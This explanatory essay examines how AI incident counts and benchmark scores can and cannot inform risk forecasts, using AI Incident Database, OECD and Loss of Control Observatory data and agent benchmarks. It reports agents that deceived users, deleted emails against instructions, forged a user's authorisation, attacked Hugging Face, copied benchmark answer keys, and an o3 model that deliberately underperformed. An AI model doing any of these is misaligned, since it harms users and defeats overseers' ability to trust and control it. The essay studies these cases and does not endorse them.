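# What benchmark scores and incident counts can say about future risk when causes are not recorded

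## What an outcome table records and what it leaves out

An outcome table lists results, such as passes, failures, incidents or scores, without the cause of each. Accident statistics and school league tables are familiar examples. Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on two kinds: counts of incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and tables of AI models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Most people who consult such tables want to know about the future. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names four uses of incident reports: stopping past harms from recurring, spotting new risks, checking whether a safety measure works, and estimating risks for insurance. All four require more than the record contains. For example, an insurer who bases next year's premium on last year's claims makes an assumption, stated or not, about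 what caused those claims.

### An incident count and a benchmark table

The AI Incident Database is a public archive, open since 2020, of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that the database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total had stayed under 100 until 2022. The previous edition, *Responsible AI* (2025), described the 233 as a record, 56.4% above the 2023 total.

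Each of the 362 incidents is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated", as defined by Atherton and McGregor (2026) in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. If so, they exclude the event. Each included event adds one to the total, though the events vary widely. In September 2026 the newest entries on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page included an AI medical scribe that reportedly wrote a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's record, and a police officer who reportedly tracked a woman through a licence-plate reader system.

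A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover several news stories and more than one victim. Editors file all reports of the same event under one incident number, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that some entries contain hundreds of instances of a harm and others contain one, so they treat the database as a lower bound on harm.

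The AI Incident Database's editors can only file incidents that have become public. American law requires airlines to report accidents, but no comparable duty existed for AI when the collection began, so the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* page describes its contents as "public incidents". Some governments have since introduced reporting duties, which Mengesha and colleagues regard as narrow. Yearly totals also change after publication, because editors date an incident by when it happened rather than when they added it. For example, an entry that appeared on the home page in September 2026 concerns a knife attack in Zürich on 1 October 2024, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. It counts toward the 2024 total, which Stanford had already printed as 233 in two successive reports.

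*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, observed that safety researchers lacked the means to track AI incidents at the population level. Six years later, the editors, Atherton and McGregor, are more cautious. They call the archive weakest when treated as a complete statistical census, and they warn that an incident's title is not a finding of "legal liability or technical causation". Answering the but-for question places an AI system somewhere in the chain of events but does not explain why the system did what it did. The reports behind an entry may contain a good deal about the reasons, but the count of 362 leaves that information out.

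Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is the leaderboard for a test of 2,500 difficult questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The company Scale AI built the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In the autumn of 2026 the leaderboard had 55 entries, with scores from 2.72% to 54.80%. Anthropic's model Sonnet 5.5, at a setting labelled "xhigh", scored 46.12%, or 1,153 right answers. Each row gives the score of a model at a particular setting. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a separate ranking on the same exam, lists Claude Opus 5 at both 54.9% and 54.4%, according to how much effort the operator allowed it.

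A single percentage score does not show which questions a model answered correctly. Two models with equal scores may have solved quite different questions, and only a more detailed record can show this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is one such record. It is a table of 19 models and 1,792 questions that marks each recorded answer right or wrong, but only 39% of its cells are filled. Even a complete table would not show whether a right answer came from knowledge, a lucky guess or a leaked answer key.

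### Describing, comparing and forecasting

People use both tables to describe the past, to compare systems or years, and to forecast. A description, such as the 362 incidents that editors recorded for 2025, requires little more than clear counting rules. A comparison, such as the increase of 129 from 2024, requires that the same rules were applied to both sides. Readers can easily turn a comparison into a claim about causes, for example by concluding from a rise in incidents that AI became more dangerous. The total can also rise because more people use AI or more journalists write about it. A forecast requires the stronger assumption that whatever produced the old results will keep producing results in the same way.

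Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Counterfactual prediction estimates what would have happened had the world been different, which any causal claim requires. The word "forecast" can refer to either kind of prediction. Estimating how many failures an operator should expect if nothing changes is plain prediction, while estimating how many she should expect if she installs a safeguard is counterfactual prediction. Skill at the first does not carry over to the second. Their example is an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. An earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death, but that does not mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that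 an analyst may establish a causal effect and still be unable to predict individual cases well.

### The terms

A count is the number of recorded events. A rate is a count divided by exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur." Exposure can be measured in miles driven, conversations held, or questions asked. In aviation, for example, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's page on its criteria. The benchmark score is a rate because the number of questions is known to be 2,500, but the 362 incidents are only a count. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies knows how many people used the systems or how often, and Atherton and McGregor advise against reading the counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

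A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a group of past cases, called the reference class. A forecaster uses it as the probability of that outcome in a new case. Sonnet 5.5's base rate of success on this exam is 46.12%. That figure is relevant to a question about Belgian tax law, for example, only if the question belongs in the reference class.

Next to the 46.12% stands "±1.95". This is a 95% confidence interval, a range that comes from a method which, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate 95% of the time. The usual formula for a proportion p in n trials is

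p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

and with p = 0.4612 and n = 2,500 it gives 1.95 percentage points, the figure in the table. Scale Labs ranks models by these intervals: one model counts as better than another only if the lower end of its interval lies above the upper end of the other's. By that rule the entries listed second to sixth, from 46.50% down to 44.32%, share second place. But the interval allows only for the luck of the draw, as though the 2,500 questions were a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. It makes no allowance for wrong answer keys, or for users whose questions are of another kind.

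Cases are exchangeable when their order and labels carry no information. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable because shuffling the record removes nothing a forecaster could use. Past cases can represent the next one only if it is exchangeable with them. This is an assumption about the world, and the table rarely shows whether it holds.

Finally, a quantity is identified if the available data and stated assumptions determine a single value for it, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a range. Unlike a confidence interval, this range may not shrink at all with more data of the same kind.

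### One table, two worlds

Suppose a company runs an AI system 1,000 times and it fails 10 times. The outcome table records 1,000 runs, 10 failures, and a 1% failure rate. Different situations could have produced this same table.

In world A, each run fails at random with a probability of 1%, whatever the input. In world B, 1% of inputs contain a certain trigger, such as a date in an unusual format, and the system fails on all of those inputs and no others.

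The tables are the same in both worlds. As long as inputs arrive at random from the same mix, the number of failures also follows the same probability distribution, and the formula above gives an interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6% in either world. A million runs would narrow the interval to about 0.02 percentage points on each side of the observed rate, but the company still could not tell which world it was in.

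Now let something change. Expected failures in the next 1,000 inputs are as follows.

| What changes | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| The trigger becomes five times as common | 10 | 50 |
| The system retries once after each failure | 0.1 | 10 |
| A filter blocks every input with the trigger | about 10 | 0 |

A retry is a natural remedy, but it reduces failures only in world A. There, an input now fails only if two independent attempts both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. In world B, the second attempt runs on the same input, with the same trigger, and fails again, so the rate stays at 1%. An engineer who assumed world A but was in world B would report a hundredfold improvement when there was none.

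The ten failures could also be a mixture. If about half were random and half came from the trigger, a fivefold increase in the trigger would lead to about 30 failures. If the company assumes that every failure is of one sort or the other, it can conclude from its table only that the expected number after such an increase is between 10 and 50. Further testing on the old mix of inputs will not narrow that range much, because the share of each sort will still be uncertain.

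As long as the mix of inputs stays the same, new runs are exchangeable with old ones in both worlds. Once the trigger becomes more common, new runs are still exchangeable with old ones in world A but not in world B, and the company cannot tell from its total which is the case.

Rerunning the ten inputs that failed would distinguish world A from world B. In world A all ten would most likely pass (the chance is about 90%), and in world B all ten would fail. A million runs could not settle the question, but these ten would. They require a record of which inputs failed, which somebody discarded when adding up the total.

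### Causes of events and reasons for decisions

The trigger in world B is a cause because it makes the failure happen. Some outcome tables list decisions instead of failures, and they may leave out a reason, meaning the consideration that someone based the decision on and that is supposed to justify it.

An outcome table might show that a licensing office refused 10 of 1,000 applications, but not why. Perhaps the officials refused every applicant who lacked an insurance certificate. Then an applicant with a certificate will be approved, one without it will be refused, and the base rate of 1% is a poor guide for either of them. Or perhaps one official was tired on Fridays. Tiredness would be a cause of the refusals but not a reason for them. If the missing certificate was the reason, fairness requires the office to refuse the next applicant without one, but it wouldn't require the office to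 keep refusing people on Fridays because an official had been tired.

Courts deal with both causes and reasons. In a claim for damages, a court has to decide what caused an injury, often by asking the same but-for question that the database's editors use. When a court follows an earlier ruling, it looks for the reason behind it, but sometimes the earlier court published only the result. Somebody might still discover a missing cause, as the company could by running its ten inputs again, but a ruling may never have had a single reason, for instance if three judges agreed on the result for different reasons.

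An outcome table is still useful despite both gaps. The company that expected about 10 failures from an unchanged mix of inputs was right in both world A and world B, without needing a theory of how its system worked. Whether it was right about a changed mix, a retry or a filter depended on which world it was in. For incident counts, benchmark scores and court records, the question is which judgements hold in both worlds and which require finding out which world we are in.

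## What makes an incident count rise or fall

Before an AI failure adds one to a public total, somebody has to use an AI system, the use has to lead to harm, and word of the harm has to reach the people who keep the total. A change at any of these points could have produced the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three influences on a raw count, and they multiply:

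recorded count = reporting propensity × exposure × harm per exposure.

Reporting propensity is the chance that a harm enters the record. Harm per exposure is how often an opportunity for harm leads to harm, whether or not anyone reports it. As long as each entry stands for one real harm, the equation is true by definition, because it only splits the count into factors. It is useful when there is outside evidence about one of the factors.

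### One doubled count, several histories

Suppose 1,000 harms occurred in a million uses of some system last year, and a database recorded 100 of them as incidents. This year it records 200. Any of the following could explain the increase.

| History | Uses | Harms per 1,000 uses | Harms | Share recorded | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
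| Use doubled | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Each use became twice as harmful | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Reporting doubled | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Use quadrupled, harm per use halved | 4,000,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Reporting quadrupled, harm per use halved | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 40% | 200 |

In the year shown in the last row, the system did half as much harm as before, but the reported total doubled only because people reported a larger share of that harm.

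Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives a similar list of explanations for a doubled count. He calls the missing figure for exposure the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance and holds that a numerator without a denominator is uninterpretable. This is a little too strong, since the 200 records still show that at least 200 harms occurred. Adding the denominator would also settle less than his claim suggests. If a regulator learned that use had stayed at a million, three of the five histories would remain possible. The system became more harmful in one, less harmful in another, and neither in the third.

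Regulators of driverless cars can count incidents per mile, but most other fields have no agreed unit of use. Santoro describes three candidates for AI in hospitals, which are every output a model generates, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If ten harms occurred in 1,000 encounters, during which clinicians responded to 5,000 recommendations and the software generated 100,000 outputs, the rate would be 1% per encounter, 0.2% per recommendation or 0.01% per output. The choice of unit can also change the trend. If an update makes the software generate twice as many outputs per patient, and patients come to harm as often as before, harm per output halves while harm per encounter stays the same. Even a well-defined rate would not show what caused the harms, as Santoro points out, because some patients would also have come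 to harm without AI.

### How a harm becomes an entry

Reporting propensity depends on several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe six: somebody must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it and disclose it, and the report must then reach a database and fall within its scope. If half of the remaining harms pass each step, 1.6% are counted. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% are counted, so a modest improvement at every step would make the count about three times as high with no change in the harm.

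Some harms are much more likely than others to be recorded in an incident database. A shocking reply from an American chatbot will probably be recorded if it spreads on social media. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not, because no single applicant can see the pattern. The AI Incident Database (2025) noted in its review of that summer's entries that antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok received sustained coverage, while manipulated clips that circulated in conflict regions with little international media attracted less scrutiny.

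Companies seldom report their own incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. Reports depend instead on a small number of volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. If a few of the busiest stopped submitting, the count would fall.

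The count also depends on how fast editors work. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026. That figure covers what editors processed in those three months, so it is not comparable with the yearly totals, which group incidents by the date they occurred.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for judging risk from such records. It starts with a written question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Their main case study covers conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations, per calendar year, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. This wording fixes both the numerator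 and the denominator, so nobody can later divide teenage deaths by the number of all chatbot users.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. The paper sorts evidence into four tiers. In Tier 1 she takes the figure from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes that companies must report. In Tier 2 she combines partial sources and uses incident databases as a lower bound on harm. In Tier 3 she asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, she moves to Tier 4 and abstains. Mengesha and colleagues regard abstention as a finding because it shows where data are missing. They abstained in two of their own examples, on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake scams.

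Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the trend in harm per exposure. The two trends together determine a category.

| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Concentrating | Escalating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Receding | Mitigating |

A case is Unclassifiable when the evidence cannot establish one of the trends. The categories describe direction, not scale, so a "mitigating" harm can still hurt more people every year.

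No public source counts conversations about self-harm, so the case study relies on Tier 2 evidence. Mengesha and colleagues used ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States to estimate that American weekly users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI said in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every platform in every week and estimated an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

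OpenAI had also published grades for its models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind. The paper uses these to assume that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. It then estimates that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this ratio inverted, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion is correct.) That makes the case Mitigating, although the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues simulated many combinations of estimates, with a margin of a factor of two in either direction for harm and 1.5 for exposure. Mitigating received 58.6% of the weight, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. The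 margins are rough judgements, so the weights are rough too.

The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but the case study calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable replies. Dividing harm by exposure therefore leaves only that share, which fell from 60% to about 33%. An error in the 0.15% exposure estimate would not affect this trend if the estimate were wrong by the same factor in both years. But the trend depends entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models, and it could be much weaker than it looks if the graders were too generous to the newer ones.

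Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that every platform behaves like ChatGPT is also doubtful, since OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. However, the overall rate of undesirable conversations could still have fallen even if other platforms did not improve. Suppose a third of the 12 million conversations in 2025 took place on other platforms, where the rate stayed at 60%. Those platforms would contribute 2.4 million undesirable conversations and ChatGPT about 2.7 million, for an overall rate of 42%. But an average over all users can hide a worsening for some of them. Most of the widely reported deaths involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps that tend to agree with the user, and a separate estimate for those apps might differ.

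Finally, the "harm" in this estimate is a bad reply. How many of the 4 million conversations led to an injury is unknown.

### Duplicates and composite stories

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two incident databases for the same harm over the same two years and got very different results. The databases were the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated material. It held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote.

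| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, assessed number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Estimate from OpenAI's and other figures | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

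Cleaning removed 81 of the OECD monitor's 85 entries. Many were duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that newspapers revisit months later can enter again as a new event. Other removed entries were composite stories, which report a pattern or a general concern rather than a particular event.

Composite stories had an even larger effect on the AI Incident Database's harm count. Of the database's twelve matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composites. Two of the composites, one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, account for nearly all of the increase in the count from 2 to at least 10,014. Mengesha and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that both databases show an increase, as their main estimate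 does, but this is weak support. Their software is meant to return no estimate when either year has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. The cleaned OECD figure for that year is one.

The equation at the start of this section treats each entry as one real harm, but this is often untrue of entries in the OECD monitor. OECD software classed a 5% reduction in the workforce at Barclays as an AI incident because the bank was using more AI. In July 2026 the monitor entered a report by Australia's online-safety regulator as a single incident. The report criticised several large platforms for underusing AI tools that detect child sexual abuse. Neither label is absurd, but a total that combines such entries with chatbot suicides and car crashes has no clear unit. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged duplicates, including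 those already in two other archives, which left 6,129 incidents from the monitor.

### Posts about AI agents in July 2026

Another OECD entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), logs as one incident the news that a different monitor, the Loss of Control Observatory, had recorded over 300 incidents in July. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for cases in which AI systems deceive users, ignore instructions or get round restrictions. The July figure was almost double June's, and several reports presented it as a record, including The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

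The Observatory gathers its cases from the social network X, using a method described in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). Software collected posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chat, and contained either a word connected with deception or an expression of shock or fear. It found 3,391,950 such posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remainder from 0 to 9 for evidence of "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. After duplicates were removed, 698 incidents scored 5 or more. In one, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after being told several times to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message authorising a deployment and then claimed that the user had sent it.

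The total depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Its collectors searched differently and set a stricter standard, so the gap between 44 and 698 is weak evidence about how agents behave.

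Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in reporting. Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 to 319. Over the same months, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. If people had merely been complaining more, the three figures should have grown at similar rates, so the gap is good evidence against that explanation. Users may still have got better at documenting what they saw, for instance by attaching a full screenshot instead of writing a sentence, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The comparison also does not separate changes in the models' behaviour from changes in how much work people gave them. Developers released several new agent products in those months, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents carried out.

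Suppose the incident count rose by a factor of 4.9 while reporting propensity rose by a factor of between 1 and 3 and the use of agents by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. Then harm per exposure changed by a factor of between 0.54 (4.9/9) and 3.3 (4.9/1.5), so it could have fallen by almost half or more than tripled. Figures from the companies on how many tasks their agents performed would narrow this range, but more posts from X would not.

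The July rise needs even more caution, because July was full of news about AI agents. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August by a security think tank, counts several incidents that had surfaced in the previous few weeks in which models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. About 700 OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository Hugging Face in July. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report on the Observatory, presents the new figures in the context of these events.

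The likely effect is what drug safety specialists call stimulated reporting, in which publicity about a harm prompts people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. A programmer whose agent overwrites a file in June may just restore the backup. If the agent does the same thing in late July, after she has read about rogue agents, she may post a screenshot with the word "rogue". The Observatory's search depends on words for deception and alarm, so posts also become easier to find when people pick up those words from the news.

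The published totals are another reason to give the doubling little weight. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged around 230 incidents a month, so June, with somewhat more than 150, was a quiet month and July was partly a return to the earlier level. The Observatory had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or ten a day, which is about the same rate as in July's "record".

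The July rise may still reflect a real increase in incidents, since more people were using more capable agents and the incidents in the news were real. To estimate how much of the rise was due to publicity, one could check how many of July's posts described events from earlier months. One could also check whether minor incidents increased more than serious ones, since publicity should have the greatest effect on cases that people would normally not bother to report.

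### How drug regulators use reports without a denominator

Shaffer Shane and colleagues liken their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. Drug regulators have worked with such reports for decades, usually without knowing how many people took the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that a report in its own collection does not prove that the drug caused the event. The FDA does not receive reports of every event, and it sometimes receives two reports of the same event, one from the patient and one from the manufacturer. Publicity and the length of time a drug has been on the market also affect how many people report. For these reasons, the FDA warns that nobody can use the reports to calculate how often an event occurs in the population.

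Regulators ask the more modest question of whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure of this is the proportional reporting ratio. The following example uses invented numbers for a new drug and reports of liver injury.

| | Liver injury | All other events |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

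The ratio is

(a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d)) = (30/1,000) / (1,000/200,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

Liver injury is six times as common among reports on the new drug as among reports on other drugs. This ratio can be calculated without knowing how many patients took each drug, because exposure cancels. If twice as many patients took the new drug, a and b would both double and the ratio would still be 6. A general tendency to report more about new drugs also cancels. One widely used screening rule flags a drug-event pair when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

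The ratio depends partly on how many other reports a drug has, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that the new drug carries six times the risk of liver injury. Suppose a second new drug has the same number of patients and also 30 reports of liver injury, but often causes nausea and so has 5,970 other reports. Liver injury is then 0.5% of its reports and its ratio is 1. The screening rule flags only the first drug, although patients on both reported liver injury equally often. The ratio equals the relative risk only if the drug has as many reports per patient overall as its comparators and people report liver injuries equally readily for all of them.

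Stimulated reporting also doesn't cancel out of the ratio when it concerns one drug and one event. If a newspaper story about the first drug and liver injury tripled such reports from 30 to 90, the ratio would rise from 6 to 17 with no additional injuries. Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. They read the individual reports, check whether the timing fits and what else the patient was taking, and then look for a study where the number of people who took the drug is known.

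An analyst could apply the same ratio to AI incidents by checking whether self-harm makes up a larger share of the entries for one company's chatbot than for others. The number of users would cancel out, and so would the company's fame if it attracted reporters to all of the company's failures equally. A series of lawsuits about self-harm at that company would not cancel out, so the analyst would have to read the entries to find out whether the lawsuits explained a larger share.

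### Whether the biases stay the same

Databases built from news reports are still the best public record of most AI harms, and Mengesha and colleagues would rather interpret them carefully than wait for broader reporting laws. They also argue that a trend can be accurate even when the totals are not, provided the database catches the same share of harms each year. If it catches 1% of harms every year, a doubled count still means twice as many harms.

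So reporting only has to be stable, not good, but most of the evidence suggests that it isn't stable. For self-harm, the OECD monitor had eight entries for one individual case in 2024 and 77 entries for three cases in 2025, or about 26 per case. The numbers are tiny, and cleaning removed composite stories along with duplicates, but the inflation of the count seems to have tripled in a year when the subject became prominent. The raw count rose roughly tenfold, while the number of cleaned cases rose threefold.

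A change in the mix of harms can also change the average reporting propensity, even when the propensity for each kind of harm stays fixed. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database, shows that incidents involving systems that generate images, voices or video have risen sharply since 2022, to around half of those reported. Suppose a database records 20% of deepfake harms, which tend to be conspicuous, and 2% of harms from automated decisions. In a year with 100 deepfake harms and 900 of the other kind, it would record 38 incidents. If the next year brought 500 of each, it would record 110, even though the total number of harms was 1,000 in both years. Analysts can reduce this problem by following one narrowly defined harm at a time, as Mengesha and colleagues' written question requires.

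If reporting may have changed, it helps to calculate how large a change would explain the whole trend. For the AI Incident Database's rise in 2025, reporting would have had to increase by 55%, which more active volunteers or heavier news coverage could plausibly explain. For the Observatory's rise over the winter, it would have had to increase by a factor of 4.9. Background posts grew by a factor of only 1.7, so it would take an unusual kind of change in reporting to explain the whole rise. The number of such incidents therefore probably did increase, though this may reflect heavier use of agents rather than worse behavior by them.

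Some uses of incident records do not depend on how consistently incidents are reported. One well-documented case in which an agent impersonated its user is enough to show that this can happen outside a laboratory. An engineer can also use a cluster of similar cases to decide where to look first. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter aviation, judges its own sector's reports well suited to showing where risk is concentrated, but not yet refined enough to measure how much it has changed.

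When a harm is very common, or too private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data instead of incident counts. Their case study supports this, because its estimate of between 2.4 and 4 million conversations depends almost entirely on a few percentages that OpenAI chose to publish in October 2025. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

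## What a benchmark score shows and what it predicts

A benchmark score has the denominator that most incident counts lack, but few people care about a benchmark's questions for their own sake. A company that chooses a model for its high score assumes that the model passed because it has some ability, that this ability will help with the company's own work, and that the model will do no damage while doing that work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a table of passes and failures cannot confirm any of these assumptions. An AI agent carries out a task through many separate actions, such as searching the web or editing files, and a log is the record of those actions.

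A benchmark score has internal validity if it reflects the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity if that ability carries over to other settings. A score can lack either kind of validity, and a reader can't tell this from the results table alone.

### False passes and false failures

An agent can pass a task without the ability the task is meant to test. In one of the cases Kirgis and colleagues collected, evaluators asked agents to answer factual questions by researching them online, and some agents found the benchmark's own dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. In another, agents asked to fix bugs in a program found a later version of the code with the bugs already fixed. Finding an existing answer takes some skill, but not skill at research or debugging, and it doesn't help with a problem nobody has solved yet.

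An agent can also be marked as failing a task it could do, because it lacked a tool or because the grading was wrong. When researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, installed software packages that were missing from a cybersecurity test, performance rose by 10%. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and a benchmark understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers.

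A model may also refuse a task, which most benchmarks record as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute found that refusals had lowered its estimates of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The distinction matters for a forecast because rephrasing a request may overcome a refusal but not a lack of skill. In rare cases, a model underperforms on purpose. During one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because too good a result would count against it.

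False passes raise a score and false failures lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If 12 of the passes came from shortcuts and every failure was genuine, the agent has shown that it can do 48. If every pass was genuine and 15 of the failures came from missing tools, it could have done 75.

Even a model with genuine ability may not do the job well enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Many of these worked but were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. A benchmark can also understate what a determined user would achieve. In one analysis of cyberattack tests, agents kept improving as evaluators let them process more text, up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words),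 far more than most evaluations allow.

A failure rate also doesn't show how bad the failures were. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a branch of the project both receive a zero.

### Errors in half of an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks by the software company Sierra. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and follows a written policy as it looks up and changes bookings in a database. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

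The usual measure on this benchmark is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row, written pass^5. If an agent attempts task i on n_i occasions and succeeds on c_i of them, the estimate over T tasks is

pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(c_i, 5)/C(n_i, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. With exactly five attempts, a task counts only if all five succeed. An agent that has an 80% chance of success on every task therefore scores only 33% (0.8⁵), while an agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80%. Their ordinary success rates are the same.

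The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and in the other eight the database or the grading was faulty. An agent that works correctly will usually fail such a task. When they dropped all 25, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, and they concluded that the benchmark had understated the models' capability by about half.

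An analyst who knew nothing about errors could have produced practically the same rise by dropping the 25 hardest tasks. The full benchmark averaged 20.8%, so the 25 dropped tasks averaged just 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Even if agents had never passed any of them, the other 25 would have had to average only 41.6% to give the same overall score. Dropping the 25 hardest tasks would therefore have given a score between 40.0% and 41.6%.

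One explanation for the 1.6% is that a wrong answer key makes failure almost certain. The other is that the researchers looked for faulty tasks among the failures. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively badly. They then had language models look for faulty tasks, with instructions to set aside any attempt that had passed. The researchers checked the results by hand, but this search was very unlikely to find errors that let agents pass when they should have failed.

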